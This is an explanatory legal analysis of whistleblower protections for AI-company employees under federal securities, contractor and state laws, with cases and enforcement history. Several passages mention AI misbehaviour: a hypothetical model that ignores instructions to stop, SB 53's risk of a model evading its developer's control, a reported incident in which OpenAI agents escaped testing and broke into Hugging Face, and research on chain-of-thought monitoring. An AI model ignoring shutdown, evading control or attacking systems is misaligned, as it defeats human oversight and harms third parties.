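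*Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, lists factors that other judges have used:

- how the employee got the documents
- whom she gave them to
- what they contained
- why she took them
- what the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence in some other way

A researcher does well on most of these if she keeps a two-page test summary that she received in the course of her work and gives it only to her lawyer and the SEC. If she downloads a folder that also contains model weights, she does badly, even if her suspicion of fraud is correct. She could often avoid the risk of taking documents by writing down their titles, dates and locations, so that the SEC can demand them from the company.

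Copying confidential documents can also reduce what an employee recovers if she wins. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, the employer learned after firing a secretary that she had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court held that if the employer would have fired her for the copying alone, her back pay should generally stop on the date it found out, and she should not get her job back. Courts would probably take the same approach under Sarbanes-Oxley.

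### Deadlines and the route to court

An employee has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department, whose workplace-safety agency, OSHA, investigates it. The period usually starts when she learns of the decision, not when she stops work. If her company tells her on 1 March that her job will end on 30 June, she must file by 28 August. Negotiating over severance does not ordinarily extend the deadline.

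Either side can object to OSHA's findings and have a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the Administrative Review Board. A loss at OSHA therefore does not end the employee's case if she objects in time. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can start again in federal court with a jury, as Murray did.

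Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the Act's first three years and found that employees won only 3.6 percent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those that administrative law judges decided. These figures leave out settlements. They also predate 2010, when Congress doubled the original 90-day deadline and extended the Act to more subsidiaries, so they are a poor guide to an employee's chances now.

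Dodd-Frank lets an employee who has reported to the SEC sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department. She has six years from the retaliation, or three years from when she knew or should have known the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. It is unclear how the first two limits interact, so someone who knows at once why her company fired her would be safest suing within three years.

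Dodd-Frank, however, does not contain the contributing-factor test, and judges have often required a stronger causal link in Dodd-Frank claims. An employee of a private company who reports to the SEC may therefore have more time to sue but find retaliation harder to prove.

### Forced arbitration

Many US employees agree when hired to bring any dispute before a private arbitrator instead of a court. Since 2010, section 806 has made such agreements unenforceable for Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. Section 21F has no similar provision, so two federal appeals courts have sent Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration, in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019).

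An employee who sues under both laws can end up with neither claim in court. In *Daly*, the Second Circuit sent Citigroup employee Erin Daly's Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration and dismissed her Sarbanes-Oxley claim because she had not first filed it properly with the Labor Department.

This matters most at private AI companies, where Dodd-Frank is usually the only federal remedy. If a researcher there signed an arbitration agreement, she will probably not get a jury trial. The hearing will also normally be private, so other employees and the public may never learn what she reported.

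### Back pay

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit, or arbitration if she agreed to it |
| Time limit | 180 days | Three or six years, up to ten at most |
| Advance agreement to arbitrate | Unenforceable | Generally enforceable |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Emotional distress | Available | Not among the listed remedies |
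| Reinstatement and legal fees | Available | Available |

Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, and she spends 18 months without work. She would receive her lost salary of $450,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley or $900,000 under Dodd-Frank, plus interest either way. If she earned $100,000 from consulting during those months, her loss would fall to $350,000 and the Dodd-Frank award to $700,000, because the statute doubles the back pay "otherwise owed".

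If the company discovered after four months that she had taken documents, and the *McKennon* rule applied as a result, she would get only $100,000, or $200,000 after doubling.

An employee must also make a reasonable effort to find other work. A well-known AI researcher might find a comparable job within a month, which would limit her lost salary to $25,000. Employees who can find new work fastest can therefore claim the least lost salary, so the law does little to deter a company from firing them.

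Murray won $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, plus $1,769,287.52 for legal fees and costs, almost twice the damages, before the Second Circuit set the award aside, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One*. He had asked for at least $3 million, and after the verdict the trial judge urged both sides to settle, warning of long appeals and a possible retrial (American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*).

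### Equity and reinstatement

Many AI employees lose more in equity than in salary. Suppose the same researcher held an equity grant worth $4 million at the company's latest share price, vesting evenly over four years. In 18 months out of work, she would miss $1.5 million of vesting, more than three times her lost salary.

Sarbanes-Oxley entitles a successful employee to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which is broad enough to include equity she would have earned. Dodd-Frank is less clear about equity. If its "back pay" includes equity, she could claim $3 million for those 18 months. If it means only wages, she would get nothing for the equity unless she also had a Sarbanes-Oxley claim or the court reinstated her on terms that restored it.

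The court would also have to choose a date for valuing the shares. If the price doubled between the dismissal and the trial, the 18 months of vesting would be worth $3 million instead of $1.5 million, before any doubling under Dodd-Frank. A listed company's share price is public, but a private company's shares have only the prices from its funding rounds and tender offers. The private company would probably argue for a discount because she could not have sold the shares freely, and she could reply that its own transfer rules restricted her. A court might avoid having to value the shares by ordering the company to give them to her instead of money.

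Vested shares are different because the employee still owns them. If the company retaliated by excluding her from a tender offer, she lost the chance to sell at the offer price. Her loss might be large if the company later failed, or nothing if the shares rose.

Both laws provide for reinstatement, which could restart a researcher's vesting. OSHA can order it while a Sarbanes-Oxley case is still under way, but in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) the Second Circuit refused to enforce such an order, though the judges disagreed on the reason. After several years, her project may no longer exist, and her managers may no longer trust her with the unreleased models she would need to do her job. When a return is impractical, judges can award future lost pay instead, but they have to estimate how long she would have stayed, and few people can predict what an AI researcher's job will look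 like in five years.

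## Protection under government-contractor law and state law

Some laws protect employees who report a dangerous AI system even if they can't show that someone deceived investors. Two federal statutes protect government contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and New York and Illinois use almost the same words in laws that cover private employers generally. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct, but SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI models, has made some safety failures illegal since January 2026.

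### Reports of danger by contractors' employees

Section 4701 of title 10 covers organisations that work for the Department of Defense or NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers those that work for most other agencies. The two texts, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4701* and the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4711*, are nearly identical. They protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who reasonably believe they have evidence of:

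- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of law related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employer must have a federal contract, subcontract or grant, but the wording of the statutes does not require the danger to be related to it. An engineer whose company sells software to the Navy could therefore be protected for reporting a danger in the company's consumer chatbot. A court might read the statutes more narrowly. When Representative Burlison presented a bill to amend them in July 2026, he described the danger as one "related to a contract or grant", according to the Congressional Record (2026). The text supports the broader reading, especially in section 4701, which lists danger in a separate paragraph from those about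 contracts.

The harder question for AI employees is what makes a danger "substantial and specific", a phrase Congress also used in the law for federal civil servants. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a police chief who had warned that her force was too small. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The court said the law does not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under speculative conditions. A researcher who has watched a model write working attack code can meet this test much more easily than one who fears what a future model might do.

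The employee must also tell one of these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, who investigates misconduct connected with a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- an official at the agency who oversees or manages contracts
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
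- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The rule for internal reports is slightly narrower than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects a report to any supervisor. A research lead who assigns work but has no responsibility for handling misconduct might not count, so an employee is safer copying in the compliance department. Journalists and independent evaluators such as METR are not on the list of eligible recipients.

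### Remedies and the ban on waiver

An employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the head of the agency then decides whether to order the company to reinstate and compensate her and pay her legal fees. If the agency denies relief or has not decided within 210 days of the complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says* (Dupont, 2026) reports that a former employee of a defence contractor won $1.2 million in October 2026 in a case that included a claim under section 4701.

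Both statutes borrow their rules of proof from the law for civil servants. An employee can therefore show that her report was a contributing factor by proving that the responsible official knew of it and acted against her soon afterwards. The Second Circuit suggested in Trevor Murray's case that the same evidence may not be enough under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an employee in New York could have an easier case under contractor law.

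No "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive the rights and remedies in either statute. If a separation agreement required an employee to get the company's consent before contacting an inspector general, she could ignore that requirement and still claim protection. But the statutes do not clearly prevent an employer from forcing her into private arbitration. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), a federal appeals court held that section 4712 does not prevent this, because arbitration changes only where an employee pursues her rights and remedies.

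A company ordinarily can't defend a dismissal by arguing that a government official asked for it. The exception is a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official had authority to give. This exception became more important on 20 November 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14438. The order requires contractors to tell the White House and their agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to withhold material that either considers privileged. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that the order does not mention employees and cannot override the statutes, but that no court has decided whether an instruction under it could fall within the exception. A company would probably struggle to argue that it does, since an instruction to withhold documents is not an instruction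 to fire anyone. A court may have to decide the question soon, because congressional committees are expected to ask contractors' staff for tips once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

### Which AI companies count as contractors

In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI systems on classified military networks: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Anthropic was not among them (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

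Some of these agreements may not bring a company under section 4701, which defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency". The department often buys experimental technology through "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most procurement rules. It used one in 2025 for a deal with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Section 4701 does not mention other transaction agreements, so a company could argue that its employees are not covered. An employee could answer that an agreement to supply a service for money is a contract in any ordinary sense. An employee of a company such as Microsoft or Amazon could probably avoid the argument by pointing to one of the company's many conventional government contracts.

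A researcher's employer may also not be the company that signed the contract. The contractor in OpenAI's 2025 deal was a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley expressly covers some subsidiaries and affiliates, but the contractor statutes don't mention either. A researcher employed by a different OpenAI company might have to show that her employer was a subcontractor or that the two companies were in effect one employer.

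Several developers, including Anthropic, have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. These arrangements are voluntary, and the government does not appear to be buying anything, so they probably do not make a developer a contractor. To be covered, an Anthropic employee would need to identify another federal contract, subcontract or grant. The staff of a small nonprofit that evaluates models might be covered more easily if the nonprofit has a federal research grant.

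### Intelligence work

Neither statute applies to intelligence agencies. The statutes also do not cover reports by employees of companies that work for those agencies if the report relates to an intelligence agency's activities or is based on something the employee discovered while providing services to one.

Section 4701's exception for intelligence work could exclude many of the AI uses that worry people most. The National Security Agency belongs to both the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. If an engineer helping the agency use a model finds that the model ignores instructions to stop, section 4701 does not protect her report, even if the public version has the same fault. A colleague who finds the fault while testing the public version has a better chance of protection, as long as her report does not concern the agency's use of the model. Another statute, 50 U.S.C.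 3234, protects some reports by intelligence contractors' employees, but it largely leaves enforcement to the president.

The contractor statutes do not authorise anyone to reveal classified information. An employee on a classified project can report a danger only by telling someone cleared to hear the details or by leaving the classified details out.

### The bill to widen contractor protection

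On 29 April 2026 the Senate passed S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without objection. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would remove the intelligence exception from both statutes and end the exception for official directives. It would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, expressly cover former employees, and bar companies from forcing these claims into arbitration.

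The bill appears to contain a drafting mistake. It would replace paragraph (7) of section 4701(c) with a stronger ban on waivers, but Congress renumbered those paragraphs in 2024, and the ban is now in paragraph (8). Paragraph (7) contains the rules of proof that help employees. Read literally, the bill would delete those rules and keep the old ban alongside the new one.

The House did not act on S. 874 when it arrived in May, and on 21 May the Senate passed a second version, S. 4631 (congress.wiki, 2026). On 20 July the House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, which refers to the correct paragraph but keeps the intelligence exception. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains that the two chambers must settle their differences before a bill can go to the president.

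The House planned to vote on an amended S. 4631 on 30 November, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). It postponed the vote after a member objected that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Even if the House passes the amended bill, the Senate will have to agree to the changes. The existing statutes, including the intelligence exception, therefore still applied at the start of December.

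### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers all employees of private employers. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. She can tell any government or law enforcement agency, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects her if she refuses to take part in a violation, or if her employer punishes her because it thinks she might report one.

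The standard of proof is essentially the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, including the employer's heavier burden, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees at private companies in cases that the federal retaliation laws do not cover. Securities fraud violates a federal statute, so the section protects a researcher who tells only her manager that the company lied to investors. She does not have to contact the SEC first, and the company does not have to be listed on a stock exchange.

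Section 1102.5 covers only violations of law, so it was of limited use to AI safety researchers before SB 53. That law requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages that risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A broken safety promise can therefore violate state law even if no investor heard it, and an employee can report that violation under the section.

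### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. These sections apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a *covered employee* who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk makes its activities a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

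A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
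- evade the control of its developer or user

Both the threshold and the list leave out serious dangers. A model that could help a criminal poison 40 people would not meet the threshold, and neither would a chatbot that encouraged thousands of separate suicides, since the harm must come from a single incident. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, according to FindLaw. If a researcher objects to a lawful military use of her company's model, SB 53's danger provision will not protect her, and the intelligence exception may also deny her protection under contractor law.

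The permitted recipients are California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other state agencies are not on the list, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of safety incidents under SB 53. An employee who tells that office about a legal violation can still use section 1102.5, but one who tells it about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

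SB 53 bars developers from adopting any policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making these reports. The ban resembles SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids "any action to impede", but SB 53's wording is probably narrower. A clause requiring the company's consent would probably violate both, while a clause requiring only that the employee notify the company makes reporting riskier without preventing it.

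### The anonymous channel and remedies

A *large* frontier developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The company must update her each month on its response to the report. It must also send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except those accused of the wrongdoing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

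An employee can use the channel if she honestly believes that a model is dangerous, even if that belief is unreasonable. But if the company identifies her and fires her, the ban on retaliation protects her only if she can show that she had reasonable cause for the belief. In a small evaluation team, the contents of a report may be enough to identify its author.

Greenberg Traurig lists damages, court orders and legal fees as remedies under SB 53, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law has no proper set of remedies or time limit for suing. The statute provides for legal fees and for court orders that could, for example, stop a dismissal while the case continues. It has no detailed list of damages like Dodd-Frank's, so an employee may have to rely on California's general rules to recover lost pay and equity. The attorney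 general can separately seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but unlike with an SEC award, the employee does not receive a share.

### Who falls outside SB 53

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to model weights that leads to certain kinds of harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition as ambiguous. Some jobs are easier to classify than others:

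- A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities is almost certainly covered.
- A security engineer who protects the model weights is probably covered, because stolen weights could lead to a critical safety incident.
- An engineer who trains models and learns by chance that a test was skipped is probably not covered, unless managing those risks is part of her job.
- A lawyer or finance employee who reads about the skipped test in a board paper is probably not covered.
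- A tester who works for an outside firm is almost certainly not covered, because her employer is not a frontier developer.

The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of SB 53 protected a wider range of workers, including contractors. "Illusion" seems too strong, because LawAI notes that SB 53 protects all employees who report violations of it. The training engineer would therefore be protected if she reported that the company broke its published framework. But the critics are right about dangers that are legal. If she finds a catastrophic danger that the framework does not address and no other law forbids, her protection depends on whether managing that danger was part of her job.

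LawAI also notes that these provisions apply only to employment governed by California law. A member of the same team who works in Seattle or London may have no claim under them.

### New York's Labor Law 740 and the attorney general's call

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects more people than SB 53. Since January 2022 it has covered former employees and individual contractors as well as current employees of private companies. It protects a worker who tells a supervisor or a public body about something she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She does not need a safety-related job, and the danger does not have to threaten 50 people.

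The main obstacle is that, before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. There are exceptions, for example if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence. A worker has two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, and can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious.

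This duty may affect workers who respond to the New York attorney general's appeal for information. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reported that on 17 September 2026 Letitia James urged workers who know of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state. Her office offers a confidential online portal, but a worker who uses it without first telling a supervisor may lose section 740's protection unless an exception applies. The appeal did not create a new ban on retaliation or an award.

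Mondaq lists several laws the office could enforce using such tips, including New York's data security law and, from 1 January 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, and the attorney general will be able to sue companies that do not comply. Neither duty protects employees from retaliation, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 had no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. But the Act will help employees indirectly, because section 740 protects those who report violations of the law, and these will include violations of the Act.

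### Illinois

The Illinois Whistleblower Act already covers employers generally, so employees in Illinois do not have to depend on the state's AI legislation, SB 315. Since January 2025, the Act has protected a worker who believes in good faith that her employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Good faith is easier to establish than the reasonable belief required in New York, because an honest mistake can qualify even if a careful person would not have made it.

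Illinois also has an unusual list of recipients, which includes not only government agencies, supervisors, senior officers and board members but also a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An AI company's employee in Illinois might therefore be protected when she reports a danger to a supervisor at an outside evaluator the company has hired. This probably has little practical effect, because the leading AI companies do most of their research in other states.

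### The skipped test under each law

Suppose the researcher whose company skipped its cyberattack test reports this to her manager, who has authority to investigate, and the company fires her. The company is private and has revenue above $500 million. The table compares her report with a report of a dangerous capability that breaks no law.

| Law | Report of the skipped test | Report of a danger that breaks no law | Who can use it |
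|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor statutes | Yes, if a federal contract required the test; otherwise only if she has evidence of a specific danger | Yes, if substantial and specific | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients |
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably, as a violation of SB 53 | No | Any employee in California |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, as a violation of SB 53 | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Employees in California who manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
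| New York, section 740 | Possibly as a violation of the RAISE Act from January 2027; until then, mainly as a danger | Yes, if substantial and specific | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in New York |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Only if she has evidence of a specific danger | Yes, if substantial and specific | Any employee in Illinois |

Her position is strongest in California. Her company broke its published commitment to run the test, so she can report a violation without showing that the model is dangerous. The company might argue that the commitment went beyond what SB 53 requires. The missing test would have measured whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, while the definition of catastrophic risk covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. She could answer that SB 53 requires the company to follow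 its published framework, and that she needed only reasonable cause to believe it had not.

In Illinois, and for now in New York, she would probably have to base her case on the danger itself, and a skipped test does not establish that danger. Her case would be stronger if the previous model had nearly failed the same test, or if early users had already made the new model produce working attack code.

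If the company had told its investors about the skipped test, she would have no fraud to report to the SEC, but her California claim would be just as strong because the company would still have to follow its framework.

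## Where enforcement has and has not reached AI companies

As of 4 December 2026, no public SEC order under Rule 21F-17(a) appears to name a developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Two states have sued OpenAI over safety, and a few former employees of AI and technology companies have sued over retaliation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 has drawn more attention than the retaliation suits, but no lawsuit by the three had appeared in news coverage by 4 December.

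### The SEC's orders on restrictive contracts

Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the SEC's first known case under the rule in more than a year. It is less certain whether the SEC has brought another since then. The SEC sometimes publishes small settlements without announcing them, so only a check of every order would rule one out.

The SEC has used the rule against several technology companies that do not develop frontier AI, including NeuStar in 2016, Activision Blizzard and the video-streaming company Gaia in 2023, and AppFolio in 2024. It also fined David Hansen, a co-founder of the software start-up NS8, in 2022. The SEC's cases over false AI claims, such as the one against Nate's founder, concerned statements to investors rather than employee agreements.

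### State lawsuits over safety

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had ignored "internal and external safety warnings" and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Fortune (2026). In the complaint, the state relies on its consumer-protection statute and common law, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over a July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was strictly controlled while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responded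 that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Neither state has announced a claim of retaliation or an unlawful contract, and an employee would not earn an SEC award if either state won. But both cases depend on what people inside OpenAI knew. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. Section 1102.5 would generally protect an OpenAI employee in California who gave the attorney general better evidence of a violation.

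### Why the SEC has not named an AI developer

The SEC could have investigated a developer without the public learning of it. In fiscal 2025 it closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case, a figure it had never disclosed before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). That is between three and four for each of the 303 standalone actions it filed that year, which exclude follow-up cases and routine actions over missing reports. The SEC has not published a comparable figure for fiscal 2026.

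OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may provide some evidence of whether the SEC investigated the 2024 complaint against it. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose material legal proceedings, including any it knows a government authority is planning, and companies often list serious investigations among their risks.

Private ownership is a weaker explanation, since the SEC has enforced the rule against private companies such as Monolith Resources and D. E. Shaw. Google, Microsoft and Meta also develop advanced AI and have been public for years. Private ownership may still make a bad clause harder to find, because public companies must file some of their executives' contracts with the SEC. At a private company, the SEC usually needs someone to send it the contract.

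Public companies have not recently been likely to face an SEC case either. The SEC brought only 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since the data began in fiscal 2010. These figures come from a study by Cornerstone Research and New York University, reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). Anthropic's listing in November gave its employees a Sarbanes-Oxley remedy but probably did little to increase the chance that the SEC will examine its contracts.

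The SEC has pursued small penalties before, which suggests that low penalties alone would not deter it from bringing these cases. It once settled for $19,500, and it fined Foot Locker $148,000. Richman (2026), in *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities*, interprets that fine as a sign of what the agency cares about. Low penalties also make companies more willing to settle, which should produce more public orders.

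Low penalties could discourage lawyers who work for a share of whistleblower awards from taking cases likely to end in small settlements. The median SEC settlement with a public company or subsidiary fell to $1 million in fiscal 2026, according to Randall. Roughly half of those settlements would therefore have been too small to earn a whistleblower award on their own.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, down 24 percent from 456 the year before (SEC, 2026). Standalone actions fell by 22 percent, from 303 to 235. The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) calls standalone actions the best general measure of new investigative work, and they have fallen by more than half since fiscal 2023. The remaining 113 actions in fiscal 2026 were 47 follow-on proceedings and 66 cases over missing or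 late filings, according to National Law Review.

Cases under Rule 21F-17(a) fell faster than the total. The SEC brought at least eight in fiscal 2024 and one known case in fiscal 2026. Its leaders say they want to focus on fraud and harm to investors, and a contract clause with no proven victim fits that policy poorly.

This decline can explain the period since January 2025, but not the earlier years, when the SEC brought these cases regularly and still named no AI developer. The more likely reason for those years is that few outsiders had seen the contracts. Vox did not publish OpenAI's exit papers until May 2024. The lawyers' complaint reached the SEC only about six months before the administration changed, and SEC investigations often take years. The complaint may also have been weaker than the lawyers' summary suggested, since the one public release agreement allowed employees to give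 information to any agency.

Late discovery followed by a change of priorities is therefore enough to explain the record, although it doesn't rule out a confidential investigation.

### How long old agreements stay exposed

Section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code gives the SEC five years to seek a civil penalty. The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the time runs from the violation, not from the day the SEC discovers it. An employer can therefore avoid a penalty if a secrecy clause hides an unlawful contract until the five years have passed.

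If the violation is the signing of the agreement, the limit works out as follows:

| Agreement signed | Time for a penalty runs out | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2024 | Expired |
| 2020 | 2025 | Expired |
| 2021 | 2026 | Expired, except for agreements from the last four weeks of the year |
| 2022 | 2027 | Open |
| 2023 | 2028 | Open |
| 2024 | 2029 | Open |

A later act can start a new five-year period. Suppose an employee signed a consent clause in 2019, and in 2024 the company sent her a letter citing the clause and threatening to sue. The threat would itself break the rule, so the SEC could seek a penalty for the letter until 2029. The SEC might also argue that a company violates the rule for as long as it leaves the clause in force. That argument is weaker, because a court could treat the clause remaining in force as an effect of the original violation.

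The dates in the table are not conclusive for a company already under investigation, because such companies often sign a *tolling agreement*, which pauses the limitations period while they negotiate. If the SEC obtained one from an AI company in 2024, the public would probably not know.

The SEC has ten years to seek non-penalty remedies, such as an order to stop violating the rule, so it could still issue such an order in 2029 over a 2019 agreement.

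Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* (2026) warns companies that new leadership could return to more aggressive enforcement before the five-year time limit on penalties expires. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, when the SEC would ordinarily be too late to penalise agreements signed before 20 January 2024. An exit agreement that an OpenAI employee signed on 1 May 2024 would remain open to penalties until 1 May 2029, leaving a new SEC chair little more than three months to act.

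### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Employees can sue without waiting for an agency to act. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a private California company that builds humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court in November 2025, claiming it had retaliated against him in violation of California law.

Gruendel alleges that he warned Figure's chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, one malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that he prepared a safety plan for prospective investors, and that Figure gutted it after they invested. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after he made some of his most detailed complaints. He says the company told him that its business direction had changed. Figure later said it dismissed him for poor performance and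 called his allegations false.

These remain allegations, since a case filed in November 2025 would rarely reach trial by December 2026. If they are accurate, he falls into the gap in federal protection for employees of private companies who report only internally. California's section 1102.5 fits his case better.

Gruendel also has much more law to point to than most AI safety researchers, such as those worried about what a language model might help a stranger do. A robot that can injure the people working beside it raises questions under workplace-safety law, which has existed for decades, and his complaint about the investors' safety plan raises the possibility of fraud.

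### Chatterjee v. Google

Satrajit Chatterjee's dispute with Google began with a scientific disagreement. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could lay out the components of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers, in far less time. Chatterjee, also at Google, led a group that wrote a critique of those results. Google declined to publish the critique and dismissed him in March 2022.

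Chatterjee sued in a California state court. He claimed that Google was using exaggerated results while pursuing a cloud-computing deal with another company, and that it fired him for objecting to what he believed was fraud. Google said it had dismissed him for cause and that it stood by the paper. In 2023 the court let his whistleblower claim go forward without deciding whether the results were exaggerated. Later developments in the case are less well documented. *Nature* reviewed the paper and published an addendum in 2024, but did not retract it.

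The addendum supports Google's side of the scientific dispute but does not settle the legal question, because Chatterjee needed only reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law. However, researchers often disagree about whether a result is exaggerated, and no law forbids a company to publish a weak paper. Without the cloud deal, his criticism of the paper would not have amounted to an allegation of fraud.

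Gruendel and Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, also linked their technical complaints to what their companies had told investors. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have not publicly done so.

### How OpenAI dismissed the three researchers

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on monitoring a model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also signed a petition for slower AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition.

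The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, Balesni argued inside OpenAI against new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. He circulated a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, that companies should avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he shared it with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised this and he had removed company secrets.

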